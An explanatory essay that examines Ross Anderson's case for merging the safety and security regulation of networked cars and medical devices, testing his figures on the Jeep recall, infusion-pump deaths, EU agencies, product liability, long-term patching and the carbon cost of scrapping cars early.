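# Ross Anderson on regulating the safety and security of software-driven devices

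## Why networked software joins safety to security

Ross Anderson, who died in March 2024, was professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge and wrote *Security Engineering*, a widely used textbook whose third edition appeared in 2020. In his last decade he argued that governments can no longer regulate the safety and security of a car or medical device separately once it contains software and connects to a network.

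Safety here means protecting people from injury or death caused by a product, traditionally by accident or error. Security means protecting a system against people who deliberately try to make it fail or misuse it. English is unusual in having separate words for the two. As Anderson liked to point out, the German *Sicherheit*, the Spanish *seguridad* and the Italian *sicurezza* each cover both. But in every country, safety engineers and security engineers trained separately and answered to different authorities.

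The argument grew out of a study that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, commissioned from Anderson and his colleagues Éireann Leverett and Richard Clayton. In *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy* (2017), they asked what the EU's system of safety regulation should look like a decade later, when computers would sit unnoticed inside most products. They examined road vehicles, medical devices and energy, hoping to draw lessons for the dozens of other industries the EU regulates, including toys. They submitted the study on 8 September 2016. The Commission published it a year later, and they had to mark where the law had changed in the meantime.

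### Crash tests and recalls

Cars show best how the older system worked. For decades carmakers took the view that an injured person should sue the driver responsible, and that a driver who blamed the car should sue whoever sold it. People began suing manufacturers over defects in 1917, with little effect on design. Then in the 1960s the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and Congress created what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. (Anderson dates the agency to 1966 in the study and to 1970 in the textbook. Congress passed the founding safety law in the first year and gave the agency its present form in the second.)

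The agency's staff first believed that crash tests of new models would be enough. They found that they also needed recalls, which require a maker to repair or withdraw dangerous products it has already sold. Recalls cost manufacturers money in a way that test results did not. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, whom Leverett and colleagues quote, called the turn to recalls a move "from science and planning to crime and punishment".

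Europe relies more on checks before sale. A new car model needs type approval, an official certification, before the maker may sell it. For less dangerous goods, the maker attaches a CE mark to declare that the product meets the applicable EU rules. Anderson (2018), in *Making Security Sustainable*, described how carmakers work under this system. A carmaker builds a few hundred prototypes, sends some for crash testing, obtains certification under more than 100 regulations and then sells millions of cars. Design, testing and approval take about five years, and most of the spending on safety comes before the first sale. Surprises were rare but expensive. When a Swedish journalist found that swerving to avoid an elk could roll the new Mercedes A-class, the redesign and delay cost $200 million.

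Anderson thought this system was a success, and as evidence he showed his students a film of a 1959 Chevrolet crashing into a 2009 one. The older car's steering wheel impales the dummy driver, while a person in the newer car would have walked away. He objected only that the system assumes nobody is trying to make the car crash.

### What a network connection changes

Anderson (2020) wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of the textbook, that around 2010 engineers knew two ways to make a device tolerably secure. Phones and laptops were online and full of flaws, but their makers issued monthly patches, which are software updates that repair a fault or vulnerability in a product already in use. Cars and medical devices also contained software, but their makers tested them exhaustively and kept them offline, and a repair required a physical recall. Cars and medical devices that go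 online are exposed to attack as phones are, and their failures can still kill people.

Networking a device changes who can reach it. In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled one component of a car, such as the radio, could work the brakes, because the car's internal network has no strong check on which component sent a message. Carmakers were unconcerned because the attack needed physical access, and someone with physical access can cut a brake hose. With a mobile phone link, the attacker no longer needs physical access and can be in another country.

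Software also changes how many cars a single flaw can affect. Worn parts and bad welds vary from car to car, but every car with the same software version has the same vulnerability, so an attack developed on one will generally work on the rest.

Anderson's argument rests mainly on the difference between accidental failures and deliberate attacks. Safety engineers reason with failure rates. If two protective mechanisms each fail once in a thousand uses, and fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This calculation holds only for accidents, because an attacker who can switch off the first mechanism and then the second can make both fail together.

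The same thing happens across a fleet. *Secure Systems Development*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, gives the example of a flight-control system that fails on average once in a billion hours. If 1.4 million cars each ran an equally reliable component for an hour a day, the components would run for about 511 million hours a year in total, with one random failure roughly every two years. But if an attacker learns which inputs cause the failure and can send them over the network, every car within reach can fail on the same afternoon. The risk then depends on how hard those inputs are to find and deliver rather than on the average failure rate.

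The Therac-25 accidents illustrate the point, though they involved no attacker. Between 1985 and 1987, software errors in this radiation therapy machine injured six patients, three of whom died. The manufacturer's tests had missed one fault because it appeared only when an operator edited the settings with a particular timing. A physicist at one of the hospitals eventually experimented until he could reproduce the conditions, after which a person could cause the rare accident deliberately.

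Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* uses a model to explain why makers cannot secure a product just by testing it harder before sale. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. A small team of attackers that manages 10,000 hours in a year finds about ten bugs. A defender with 100 million hours finds 100,000, a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has a 10% chance of having found any given one of the attackers' bugs, and a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten. The model assumes that bugs are independent. Real ones cluster, as Anderson conceded, and a technique that blocks a whole class of them does much better than the model suggests. Even so, an attacker needs only one bug, and no realistic amount of testing before sale would let the defender find them all.

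The maker therefore has to repair the flaw soon, in every copy sold. Safety and security regulation merge in the sense that this repair is both a security patch and a safety recall, and it changes a product that a regulator has already approved.

The weak point is the word "has". Most exploitable flaws never attract an attacker who wants to kill strangers, and in *New Directions?*, a chapter that covers self-driving cars among other things, Anderson named theft as the main threat to cars in 2020. His worst case was a state or an activist group causing thousands of crashes at once to frighten the public, which nobody had done. Whether a regulator should insist on repairs therefore depends on how much weight to give a disaster that past accident figures cannot measure. Anderson thought the possibility plainly intolerable. He seems right about flaws that attackers can exploit remotely across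 a whole fleet, but the old tolerance still makes sense for flaws that require an hour alone with the car.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to take control of a Jeep Cherokee through its touchscreen entertainment system. A journalist from *Wired* had volunteered to drive it. They slowed the car down in traffic and eventually put it in a ditch. They needed only a car's internet address to reach it. Miller told reporters that they could easily have done the same to any of hundreds of thousands of vehicles on the road, according to CIO's *Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles after Jeep hack*.

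*Wired* published the story on a Tuesday. By Thursday the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had blocked the remote route at the phone-network level, and on Friday it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Publicity, more than new knowledge, prompted this quick response. Miller and Valasek had first told the company about their research the previous October, and Rash (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler Auto Recall Highlights Rising Fears About IoT Hacking*, noted that dealers already had a software update.

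The company denied that the cars had a safety defect and said it was acting out of caution. It also stressed, as Rappler reported, that the hack had required rare expertise and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. This was true of the research but misleading about the attack, because Miller and Valasek needed long access to a Jeep only to develop their method and didn't need physical access to the Jeep they attacked. In September the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles over hacking concerns and, according to Fortune (2015), knew of no injuries from software exploitation.

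Fiat Chrysler's accounts do not support Anderson's figures for what the Jeep hack cost the company. He put the cost at over $1 billion in *New Directions?* and at "billions and billions" in a December 2019 talk, *The Sustainability of safety, security and privacy*. The company's third-quarter report (FCA 2015) does not mention the hack. It records a charge of €761 million for future recalls of every kind in the United States and Canada, following a change in actuarial method. At the exchange rate in AP's *Fiat Chrysler falls to loss amid cost of recalls*, the whole charge is about $840 million, which is less than even Anderson's lower figure. The charge also came after regulators had fined the company $105 million for mishandling 23 earlier recalls covering 11 million vehicles.

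The billion figure may nonetheless have come from this charge. A paper from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University cites the charge, in dollars rather than euros, to show what weak vehicle cybersecurity can cost.

The only estimate found for the cost of the Jeep recall is a blogger's. Borepatch (2015) allowed $15 a car for loading an update onto a USB stick and posting it to the owner, which came to roughly $20 million. That leaves out engineering, dealers' time and lawyers, and could be several times too low, but it would have to be fifty times too low to reach $1 billion. The lower figure arguably helps Anderson, because he also held that software would make recalls cheap, and here 1.4 million cars could be repaired by post.

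### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump feeds a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. Hospitals buy pumps from several makers, and the controls differ. Anderson's favourite illustration, from the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, was a pair of pumps both named BodyGuard 545. A nurse raised the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other.

In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told hospitals to stop using another pump, the Hospira Symbiq, because a researcher had shown that an attacker could change its dose settings over Wi-Fi. Nobody had died from such an attack. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson contrasted this warning with the FDA's silence on more than 300 other models. He wrote that their confusing controls were part of a problem that killed several thousand Americans a year.

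The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 300 originally described a different problem. In the original study, Leverett and colleagues wrote that at least 300 other devices had issues similar to the Symbiq's, meaning that someone might hack them, and that the FDA would not investigate how many were vulnerable. The 2019 talk instead described 200 pumps with bad controls, and the textbook described 300. In the original account, the FDA was inconsistent about security, which is a different fault from preferring security to safety. Better evidence for Anderson's point is the study's observation that the FDA appeared never to have recalled an infusion pump over usability, despite a series of complaints.

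The deaths shift too.

| Where Anderson gives the figure | What causes the deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU study, 2016 | Usability failures of medical devices | Low tens of thousands in the EU |
| Talk, 2019 | Usability failures in hospitals | About 2,000 in the UK |
| Textbook, 2020 | Infusion pumps | Low thousands in the UK, low tens of thousands in the US |

Anderson credited Thimbleby's research for the comparison with road deaths that appears in all three accounts, but he gave no calculation. The stated cause narrowed from all badly designed devices to pumps alone, while the total stayed the same. Both versions can be right only if pumps account for nearly all the deaths. The American toll is "low tens of thousands" in one part of the textbook chapter and "several thousand" in another.

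The hospital statistics quoted in the study don't settle the matter either. According to them, about 11% of UK patients suffer adverse events, of which half are preventable and a third lead to "moderate or greater disability or death". To estimate deaths from device design, we would also need to know what share of the harmed patients died and what share of those deaths the controls caused. Anderson also observed that hospitals fail to notice many such deaths because patients on pumps are often very ill already, so any total must be extrapolated. It is reasonable to believe that confusing controls kill far more patients than hackers do, but the comparison with road deaths is a guess about scale, and the version that attributes the deaths to pumps alone deserves little confidence.

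Anderson said at different times that fear of hackers drew attention away from what was killing patients and that it made them safer. In the textbook he called the FDA's reaction panic, though he allowed that people may intuitively grasp the argument about chance and choice. In the 2019 talk he was hopeful, because people "suddenly take care" once someone can hack a device.

The regulator's extra caution about hostile action is partly justified, because the absence of deaths so far is weak evidence about a risk that could arrive all at once. But in *Secure Systems Development*, Anderson illustrates public attitudes with people who shrug off a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from poor design and fear a 1-in-10,000,000 risk from hacking. It is hard to see what would justify a thousandfold difference. Security fixes can also create safety risks. When the FDA recalled 465,000 St Jude pacemakers in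 2017 after a report that attackers could reach them, patients had to have the update in hospital because there was a small risk that it would make the device fail.

There is little evidence of a benefit to safety in general. New EU rules require medical device makers to consider information security and to guard against unauthorised access. They also require post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on evidence of harm after a product is on sale. That would help with confusing keypads as much as with hacking, but Anderson traced the requirement to a scandal over defective breast implants. Withdrawing the Symbiq pump did nothing about confusing controls, and may have made the problem slightly worse where hospitals replaced it with a pump their nurses did not know.

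Anderson looked to aviation for ideas about the controls themselves. Pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft, and airlines pay for the training, so Boeing gave its 757 and 767 nearly the same cockpit to let one qualification cover both. He argued that if nurses needed a qualification for every model of pump, hospital managers would see the cost of buying six different models, and manufacturers would in time make their pumps alike.

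## Who should regulate, and with what expertise

Licensing nurses for each model of pump would be a rule for only one industry, but the European Commission had asked who should write and enforce the rules once every regulated product contains software.

Leverett and colleagues set out several options for the EU. It could create one cybersecurity regulator for all industries. It could put security experts inside each sectoral regulator, the authority responsible for a single industry such as cars or medical devices. Or it could divide the work by purpose, with one agency guarding privacy, another watching for hostile states and another protecting consumers. They recommended a mixture in which the sectoral regulators would keep most of the work and a central agency would lend them the expertise they lacked.

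### Rows and columns

In *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017) described regulation as a grid. The rows are general laws on liability, transparency and privacy, which apply to every industry. The columns are the detailed rules for cars, planes, medical devices or toys. They expected most of the hard work to be in the industry-specific rules.

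Liability law alone was not enough to make cars safe. In 1985 the EU passed a Product Liability Directive, which stops a maker from using a contract to escape liability for injury or death, and Europe went on to add type approval and specific rules on brakes, bumpers and bonnets. Lawsuits are also slow. The victims of the Therac-25 radiation machine had to rely on them, and five years passed between the first incidents and public safety reports.

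The other reason was that security means different things in different places. A factory that connects its control systems to the internet without a firewall is almost certainly negligent, but nobody can expect a pacemaker patient to run one. A single product can also have several kinds of attacker. A smart electricity meter must prevent a foreign state from cutting off people's electricity, the supplier from cheating the customer, and the customer from stealing electricity, none of which a privacy law deals with.

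Two cases from the electricity industry show how security rules can go wrong. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which regulates the reliability of the US grid, required operators to protect their critical assets against cyberattack. These included any power station capable of a "black start", or starting up while the grid is down. Engineers need such stations to restart the others after a large blackout. Hydroelectric plants can do this by opening a valve, but fossil-fuel plants generally need auxiliary diesel generators. Operators couldn't pass the cost of compliance on to their customers, and at a 2008 industry conference it emerged that plant managers were removing black-start capability to escape the rules. Some transmission companies removed internet connections from their networks for the same reason but left vulnerable dial-up and Bluetooth links in place.

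Leverett and colleagues concluded that the rules had made the grid less secure, even against random failures. Their evidence is what people in the industry told them and each other, and they don't estimate how many plants were involved. The size of the damage is therefore unknown, though the incentive is plausible.

The British government decided in 2009 to install smart meters across the country. The following year, Anderson, Leverett and another colleague asked whether it made sense to give every home a remote off switch. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, then got involved in redesigning the meters' security. It concentrated on stopping a hostile state from bringing down the grid and paid much less attention to theft by customers or fraud by power companies, although the electricity regulator worried that fraud against customers could get worse. In *What will security standardisation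 and certification look like ten years from now?*, Anderson, Leverett and Clayton (2016) asked who was responsible for protecting customers and power companies from each other.

The British case supports the argument for columns, since an agency with plenty of security expertise defended against the enemy it was used to and neglected the ones that mattered to consumers. The American case fits less well, because the reliability council was a specialist electricity body and knew what black-start plants were for. It failed to ask who would pay and what they would do to avoid paying. A few security engineers on its staff might not have asked either, which is probably why Leverett and colleagues wanted regulators to study the economics of security as well as the engineering.

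### Regulators without engineers

Few regulators had staff who could do this work. Leverett and colleagues asked what could reasonably be expected of a regulator with 100 staff, most of them economists or lawyers. They wrote that the typical medical device regulator in Europe employed no engineers and that the FDA apparently employed two. The FDA figure can't describe the whole agency, which has its own engineering laboratories for medical devices. It may refer to the staff who reviewed infusion pumps.

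Anderson wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the FDA allowed about half a day of engineering effort per medical device, and that its engineers reviewed paperwork without getting a device to try. By comparison, he and his colleagues had two person-weeks when they helped to evaluate a burglar alarm for houses and small shops.

There were also many regulators. The conference paper refers to at least 26 European agencies involved in car safety. In the full study, however, Leverett and colleagues counted 26 regulators for all transport, including rail, air and sea, and Anderson later put the number for vehicles at "over 20". Even 20 agencies would struggle to hire one good security engineer each, because government pay rarely matches what engineering firms offer and specialists with no prospect of promotion tend to leave. An agency that did find the money would probably hire a safety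 engineer first.

Regulators couldn't get the security expertise they needed from industry. A large maker of power equipment might have three or four security specialists among 10,000 engineers. Safety testers also work differently from security testers, who have to look for whatever a standard leaves out. For example, safety laboratories check electrical appliances with a "British Standard finger", a probe of fixed dimensions, to see whether someone could accidentally touch a live part.

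The Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company had installed software in its cars to cheat on emissions tests, gave regulators another reason to want their own experts. Until then, discussions of car security had mostly been about attacks by outsiders rather than by manufacturers. In his 2019 talk, Anderson warned of "bad people all the way up and down the supply chain". A regulator who depends on the manufacturer to explain the software has little defence against cheating by the manufacturer. The same problem would arise after a crash, when the manufacturer's engineers might not be frank about how easy an attack had been.

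Expertise would only partly solve the problem, though. To catch a cheating manufacturer, a regulator also needs the power to demand access to the software, but the agency that Leverett and colleagues had in mind would mainly have given advice.

### The proposed agency at work

Anderson and his co-authors proposed a European Safety and Security Engineering Agency, staffed by specialists in security, safety and usability. It would advise the European Commission and the sectoral regulators, and write standards for problems that cross industries. It would also collect reports of breaches, vulnerabilities and accidents, and try to get everyone to use the same names and testing methods. Finally, it would act as a counterweight to national security agencies, whose priorities had shaped the British smart meters.

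To show how this might work, Leverett and colleagues considered how a real series of attacks might have gone if the agency had existed. The attacks, which security companies called Dragonfly, Energetic Bear and Havex, hit energy and manufacturing firms in Europe and the United States in 2013 and 2014. The attackers first sent employees deceptive emails. Their favourite exploit used a flaw in Adobe Flash that had been public since 2011. Once inside, they installed tools for controlling the machines remotely.

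Later they changed tactics and broke into the websites of companies that supply industrial control software. Customers who thought they were downloading genuine updates installed the attackers' software instead. The attackers then searched the victims' networks for systems using OPC, a protocol for sharing live data from industrial plants. They reached somewhere in the low hundreds of companies, but there was no exact count because security firms reported different numbers.

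In the alternative version, the agency has existed since 2010. Firms that test companies' defences tell it which flaws they keep finding, and in return get early access to the combined figures. In 2013 its analysts notice a slight rise in attacks using the Flash flaw, see that some of the emails are going to energy companies, and contact the energy regulators. When infected websites turn up, the agency works with national response teams to clean them. The control-software companies already have a procedure for handling vulnerabilities, so they repair their download systems, warn customers and publish what happened. The agency also alerts the companies that make OPC software, and publishes the full technical details within a few months.

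The alert to the OPC companies is the most convincing part. These companies did not count as critical infrastructure, so ENISA, the EU's existing cybersecurity agency, had no remit to deal with them. The early detection is harder to believe. Leverett and colleagues knew in hindsight which small rise mattered, but analysts in 2013 would have seen many. Adobe had already issued a patch for the Flash flaw, but the victims still needed to install it, and an agency that collects reports cannot force them to. A lot would have depended on whether the energy regulators were able and willing to order power companies to patch.

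The case also complicates the study's generally favorable view of software updates, because the update system spread the infection. In the replay, the agency's engineers push companies to sign their updates cryptographically so that customers' machines can reject forged ones.

### Why the EU extended ENISA instead

The full study left open whether the EU should found a new agency or expand an existing one. In the conference version, Leverett and colleagues preferred a new one, for political reasons. ENISA concentrated on national security and was based in Heraklion, on Crete, which made it hard to influence legislation in Brussels. Reforming or merging EU agencies is difficult because the countries that host them object. A new agency could start with a small budget, make itself useful and lobby for a larger one.

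Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that British and French intelligence agencies had lobbied to send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Crete because they didn't want a competitor among the European institutions. He says the Brexit vote made it possible to open a proper Brussels office. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 then gave ENISA a central role in security certification and made it the main source of cybersecurity advice for other EU bodies. Anderson hoped it would use this position to get security into new safety standards.

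In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Act and enlarge ENISA's role again. It estimated in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that the new tasks would cost ENISA up to €161.3 million over five years. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, says member states broadly supported a stronger ENISA but wanted more detail on its early alerts about threats, its proposed ransomware helpdesk and the fees it would charge. Several also questioned the cost of each country lending it two national experts, 54 in total. Member states were still negotiating then, and Ireland was due to take over the Council presidency.

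Extending ENISA was probably a better choice than creating a new agency. According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page, ENISA already acts as secretariat for the network of national incident response teams. A second agency would have had to build the same contacts and ask for many of the same reports. The political argument for a new agency also weakened once governments agreed to the Brussels office.

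With this choice, the EU gave up some of what Leverett and colleagues wanted, which was an agency that understood usability and accidents and could stand up to the security services. Early alerts and ransomware support address attacks on networks and do little about confusing keypads or brake design. An agency that relies on experts lent by national governments may also find it awkward to argue with those governments.

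When several regulators share responsibility, a company may have to satisfy each of them and report the same incident to each. Britain's smart meter project stalled for years while nineteen committees argued over standards. In Spain, eight of the nine network operators formed a single consortium, and their meters cost only €40 each. The European Commission now lists poor coordination and regulatory complexity among the main problems in EU cybersecurity. It estimates that its own proposal to simplify obligations would save businesses up to €14.6 billion. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls for ENISA to become a "trusted EU coordination hub". The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the attempt to reduce overlapping obligations, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity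 Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

The Commission considered moving all cybersecurity requirements from the laws for individual industries into NIS 2, the EU's general law on the security of essential services, but preferred a narrower simplification. That seems sensible, given what happened when Britain left its meters to security generalists. The better way to reduce the burden is to let a company report an incident once and have the authorities share the report. Member states took up the reporting problem separately, and on 21 October they agreed a position on streamlining the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

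### Who hears about a flaw

An expert agency can do little unless people give it information. In the 1990s, software companies used legal threats and confidentiality agreements to try to keep flaws in their products secret. Frustrated researchers published anonymously, attackers used what they published, and the companies rushed out emergency patches. The industry eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the maker and publishes it after a fixed period. This gives the maker time to test a patch and a deadline for finishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days, and Anderson reported that makers fix more than 97% of the flaws it finds.

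Carmakers were still resisting the disclosure of security flaws in 2013. That year Volkswagen sued the universities of Birmingham and Nijmegen to delay publication of a flaw in its remote key entry system, although thieves were already exploiting it. In other industries, confidentiality agreements kept testers from reporting flaws to suppliers. A security tester would find a flaw at one company and offer to report it to the supplier, but the company would refuse. A few weeks later the tester would find the same flaw at another company.

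Leverett and colleagues wanted safety regulators to press companies to follow two international standards, one on receiving and publishing reports of vulnerabilities (ISO/IEC 29147) and one on investigating and fixing them (ISO/IEC 30111). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has since made much of this a legal duty for connected products that lack rules of their own.

Leverett and colleagues proposed that reports of breaches and vulnerabilities also go to affected users and safety regulators, with a delay where early publication would endanger unpatched systems. Under the EU's original network security directive, operators of critical infrastructure reported to a central national body, usually a security or intelligence agency, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, and some British hospitals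 had to suspend emergency admissions.

Anderson said the Commission found this "too hard". NIS 2, which replaced the original directive, requires companies to tell customers about some serious incidents, but their main reports go to cybersecurity authorities. A car or medical device regulator may hear about a relevant flaw late, or only if a colleague elsewhere passes it on.

### Medical devices

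The EU's medical device rules are the clearest example of security becoming part of a sector's safety regulation. Leverett and colleagues had suggested copying the system for medicines, in which hospitals and patients can report harm through a channel that the maker doesn't control. The new regulation added a public database of anonymised incident reports to post-market surveillance and required software, including its security, to meet the "state of the art". The EU postponed the regulation by a year to May 2021, and in 2023 gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

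Anderson called the rules a huge improvement but thought manufacturers would find ways to "wriggle". The phrase "state of the art" leaves them room to do so, because somebody has to decide what it means for a particular pump. For riskier devices, the decision usually falls to a private certification body that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Leverett and colleagues had noticed that companies seeking computer security evaluations look for the most lenient laboratory. The regulation has made security part of the assessment, but there is still a shortage of independent engineers.

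### Liability for software and services

Changes to product liability have gone further. The 1985 directive covered products but not services, a gap that Leverett and colleagues illustrated with satellite navigation. Garmin would be liable if a fault in one of its devices caused an accident, but Google would probably escape liability for the same fault in Google Maps, because Google Maps is a service. Companies therefore had a reason to move safety-critical functions from the device to a server. The study recommended closing the gap, and in 2019 Anderson reported "enormous pushback" from companies such as Google and Facebook. He later listed the recommendation among those that the Commission had found too hard.

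The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, adopts much of the idea. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. It also covers "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the maker controls them. The preamble gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system.

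The law still does not cover services as such or mere information, which leaves some doubt about how it applies to Google Maps. If a bug in the routing software sent a driver the wrong way up a motorway, the software would probably count as a defective product. If the software worked perfectly but the map was out of date, Google might argue that the map was only information. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish products from information in such cases.

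The directive also narrows a defence in the 1985 law, which let a maker argue that a defect did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence suits software poorly, because an update can introduce a defect years later. Makers can no longer use it if the defect comes from software or updates under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Injured people should also find it easier to bring a case. This has been difficult because the maker knows the design and the accident history, and in many European countries the loser pays the other side's legal costs. Courts will now be able to order a maker to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume that the product was defective. The rules still exclude damage to property used only for business, which Leverett and colleagues had considered a significant limitation.

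The old law still governs products already on the market. This matters for durable goods, since a car that went on sale in November 2026 may be on the road into the 2040s.

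## Patching products that last for decades

Someone will have to repair that car's software in the 2040s. After delivering their study, Anderson and Clayton worked out at a seminar in Germany why this would be so hard, and in 2019 Anderson presented the problem as a trilemma. If a maker certifies a product once and never patches it, the product is safe and lasts for years, until it goes online and somebody hacks it. If the maker patches it every month, as phone companies do, the certificate describes software it no longer runs. If the maker recertifies it after each patch, the cost can be "sky high" with current methods.

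That cost depends on how much a regulator wants tested again. Regulators have found a way to avoid needlessly repeating every crash and brake test after a change to the radio. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to new vehicle models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, requires a carmaker to have an approved process for updates. The carmaker checks whether an update affects anything the authority certified, and applies for an extension of the approval only if it does. In the United States, the FDA has said since 2016 that most routine security patches for medical devices need no new review. The trilemma is therefore less rigid than it sounds, although the maker still has to show that a patch to one component doesn't affect the others.

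Another option is to keep dangerous functions offline. A viewer of the 2019 talk asked why the law should force updates when it could forbid connecting important things to the internet. Anderson replied that a minister who proposed banning connected cars would be shouted out of office as a Luddite, whereas sending a container of dangerous toys back to China was politically possible. His reply addresses a total ban, but not the more modest idea of connecting the navigation system and isolating the brakes.

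Anderson approved of a similar approach for electricity substations, which last about 40 years and use control protocols that cannot check who sent a command. Operators put a firewall in front of the old equipment and replace only the firewall, every five years. He thought this much harder for a car, which has about ten interfaces, including the phone link, the remote key and the tyre-pressure sensors. People had exploited every kind at least once. Isolating the brakes would also rule out remote repairs like Tesla's in 2018, when an over-the-air update shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by nearly six metres after the magazine *Consumer Reports* had criticised it.

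### Old code and lost tools

Even five-year-old software is hard to patch, according to *Making Security Sustainable*. The original toolchain, meaning the compiler and other programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor, usually won't run on a modern computer. A maker can keep the original computers, disconnected from the internet, or move the code to a newer toolchain, but a new compiler can break code that used to work.

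Compilers can remove security protections from cryptographic software. Such software has to take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who can measure differences in timing may be able to work out the key. Programmers write roundabout code to keep the timing constant, and they overwrite keys in memory after use. But compilers are designed to make programs fast, so when a compiler detects that some of these instructions don't affect the result, it removes them.

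In *What you get is what you C* (2018), Simon, Chisnall and Anderson tested this with a simple function that picks one of two values according to a secret bit. They wrote it in four ways meant to hide the bit, and compiled each version both inside a larger program and as part of a separate library, making eight cases. In 32-bit builds at a common optimisation setting, the oldest of three releases of the Clang compiler exposed the bit in three of the eight cases, and the two newer releases each exposed it in six. They then modified the compiler so that a programmer could specify that a choice must take constant time or that a key must be erased.

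Ordinary programmers still don't have this. *Breaking Bad* (2024), a study by Moritz Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich, found that compilers were still undoing such protections in many cryptographic libraries. The official version of LLVM, the project that includes Clang, never adopted the 2018 work, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). The security company has proposed a similar feature. Developers, including Arsenault in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), were still reviewing it in May 2026. A working prototype existed eight years ago, so the delay is probably due as much to the question of who pays for maintaining compilers as to technical difficulty.

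Some software stops working without anyone changing it. Devices use root certificates to decide which servers to trust, and these certificates expire. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives the example of televisions that become useless because their makers provided no way to install new certificates.

A modern car has dozens of processors, in everything from the engine controls to the seats and wing mirrors, and many suppliers write the software. Leverett and colleagues reported that carmakers often could not get a supplier to promise long-term maintenance or hand over the source code. Nobody could maintain some of these components. Carmakers also have to test that a patched component works with the rest, using a "lab car", a rig that contains all the vehicle's processors and simulates driving. Each rig costs at least $50,000, and carmakers would rather rebuild them for new models than keep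 hundreds of old ones.

Leverett and colleagues considered making carmakers publish their source code after ten years so that other people could write the patches, but rejected the idea because of the cost of testing. An independent programmer could correct a line of code but, without a lab car, could not tell how the change affected the braking. Carmakers also can't publish code that their suppliers never gave them. Leverett and colleagues concluded that regulators would probably have to compel companies to keep patching for decades.

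The rigs would be affordable. Four hundred of them at $50,000 each would cost $20 million, or $20 a car for a company with a million old cars on the road. Engineers who still understand the code are likely to cost more than the rigs, and they eventually retire. Leverett and colleagues suggested recovering some of the money by selling spare parts. A wing mirror with a camera for lane keeping can cost $1,000 to replace, compared with $100 for an ordinary motorised one, so its maker has a reason to maintain the car's software. This would work best for cars whose owners buy original parts, and less well for the oldest cars.

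A duty to patch also does little good if the company no longer exists. When the electric-car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in 2024, after building about 11,000 cars, owners formed an association to try to keep the software working. Having the source code would have helped them, though it would not have been enough.

### The carbon cost of short-lived cars

Anderson worried that carmakers would avoid the expense of patching old cars by letting them become unusable early. He said some big companies wanted people to scrap a car after six years and buy a new one. British cars more than three years old must pass an annual inspection, and he expected mechanics to start checking that the software was up to date. The owner of a car without patches would then have to export or scrap it.

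He objected that building a car emits about as much carbon dioxide as the fuel it burns in its lifetime. He estimated that building a Mercedes E-class emits 35 tonnes. If its fuel adds another 35 tonnes over 300,000 km, the total is 70 tonnes. Three cars that last 100,000 km each would burn the same amount of fuel in total, but building them would emit 105 tonnes, bringing the total to 140 tonnes.

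For petrol cars the premise is wrong. Negri and Bieker (2025), in *Life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions from passenger cars in the European Union*, estimated that building a medium-sized petrol car emits 7.2 tonnes of greenhouse gases. Over 20 years and 240,000 km, the car emits 235 grams per kilometre including production, or about 56 tonnes in total, of which production is 13%. Building a battery electric car emits 10.4 tonnes, including 3.9 for the battery, but the car emits only 63 grams per kilometre over its whole life.

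Subtracting production leaves about 205 grams per kilometre for running the petrol car and 20 for the electric one. Anderson's comparison then looks like this:

| | Building one car (tonnes) | Driving 300,000 km (tonnes) | One car (tonnes) | Three cars (tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's E-class | 35 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 100% |
| Medium petrol car | 7.2 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 21% |
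| Medium electric car | 10.4 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 37.1 | 128% |

Scrapping petrol cars early raises emissions by about a fifth, rather than doubling them. For electric cars the increase is larger than Anderson calculated, because most of their emissions come from production. That result assumes Europe's electricity will get cleaner, as Negri and Bieker expect. If the electricity supply stayed as it was in 2023, the increase would be about 76%.

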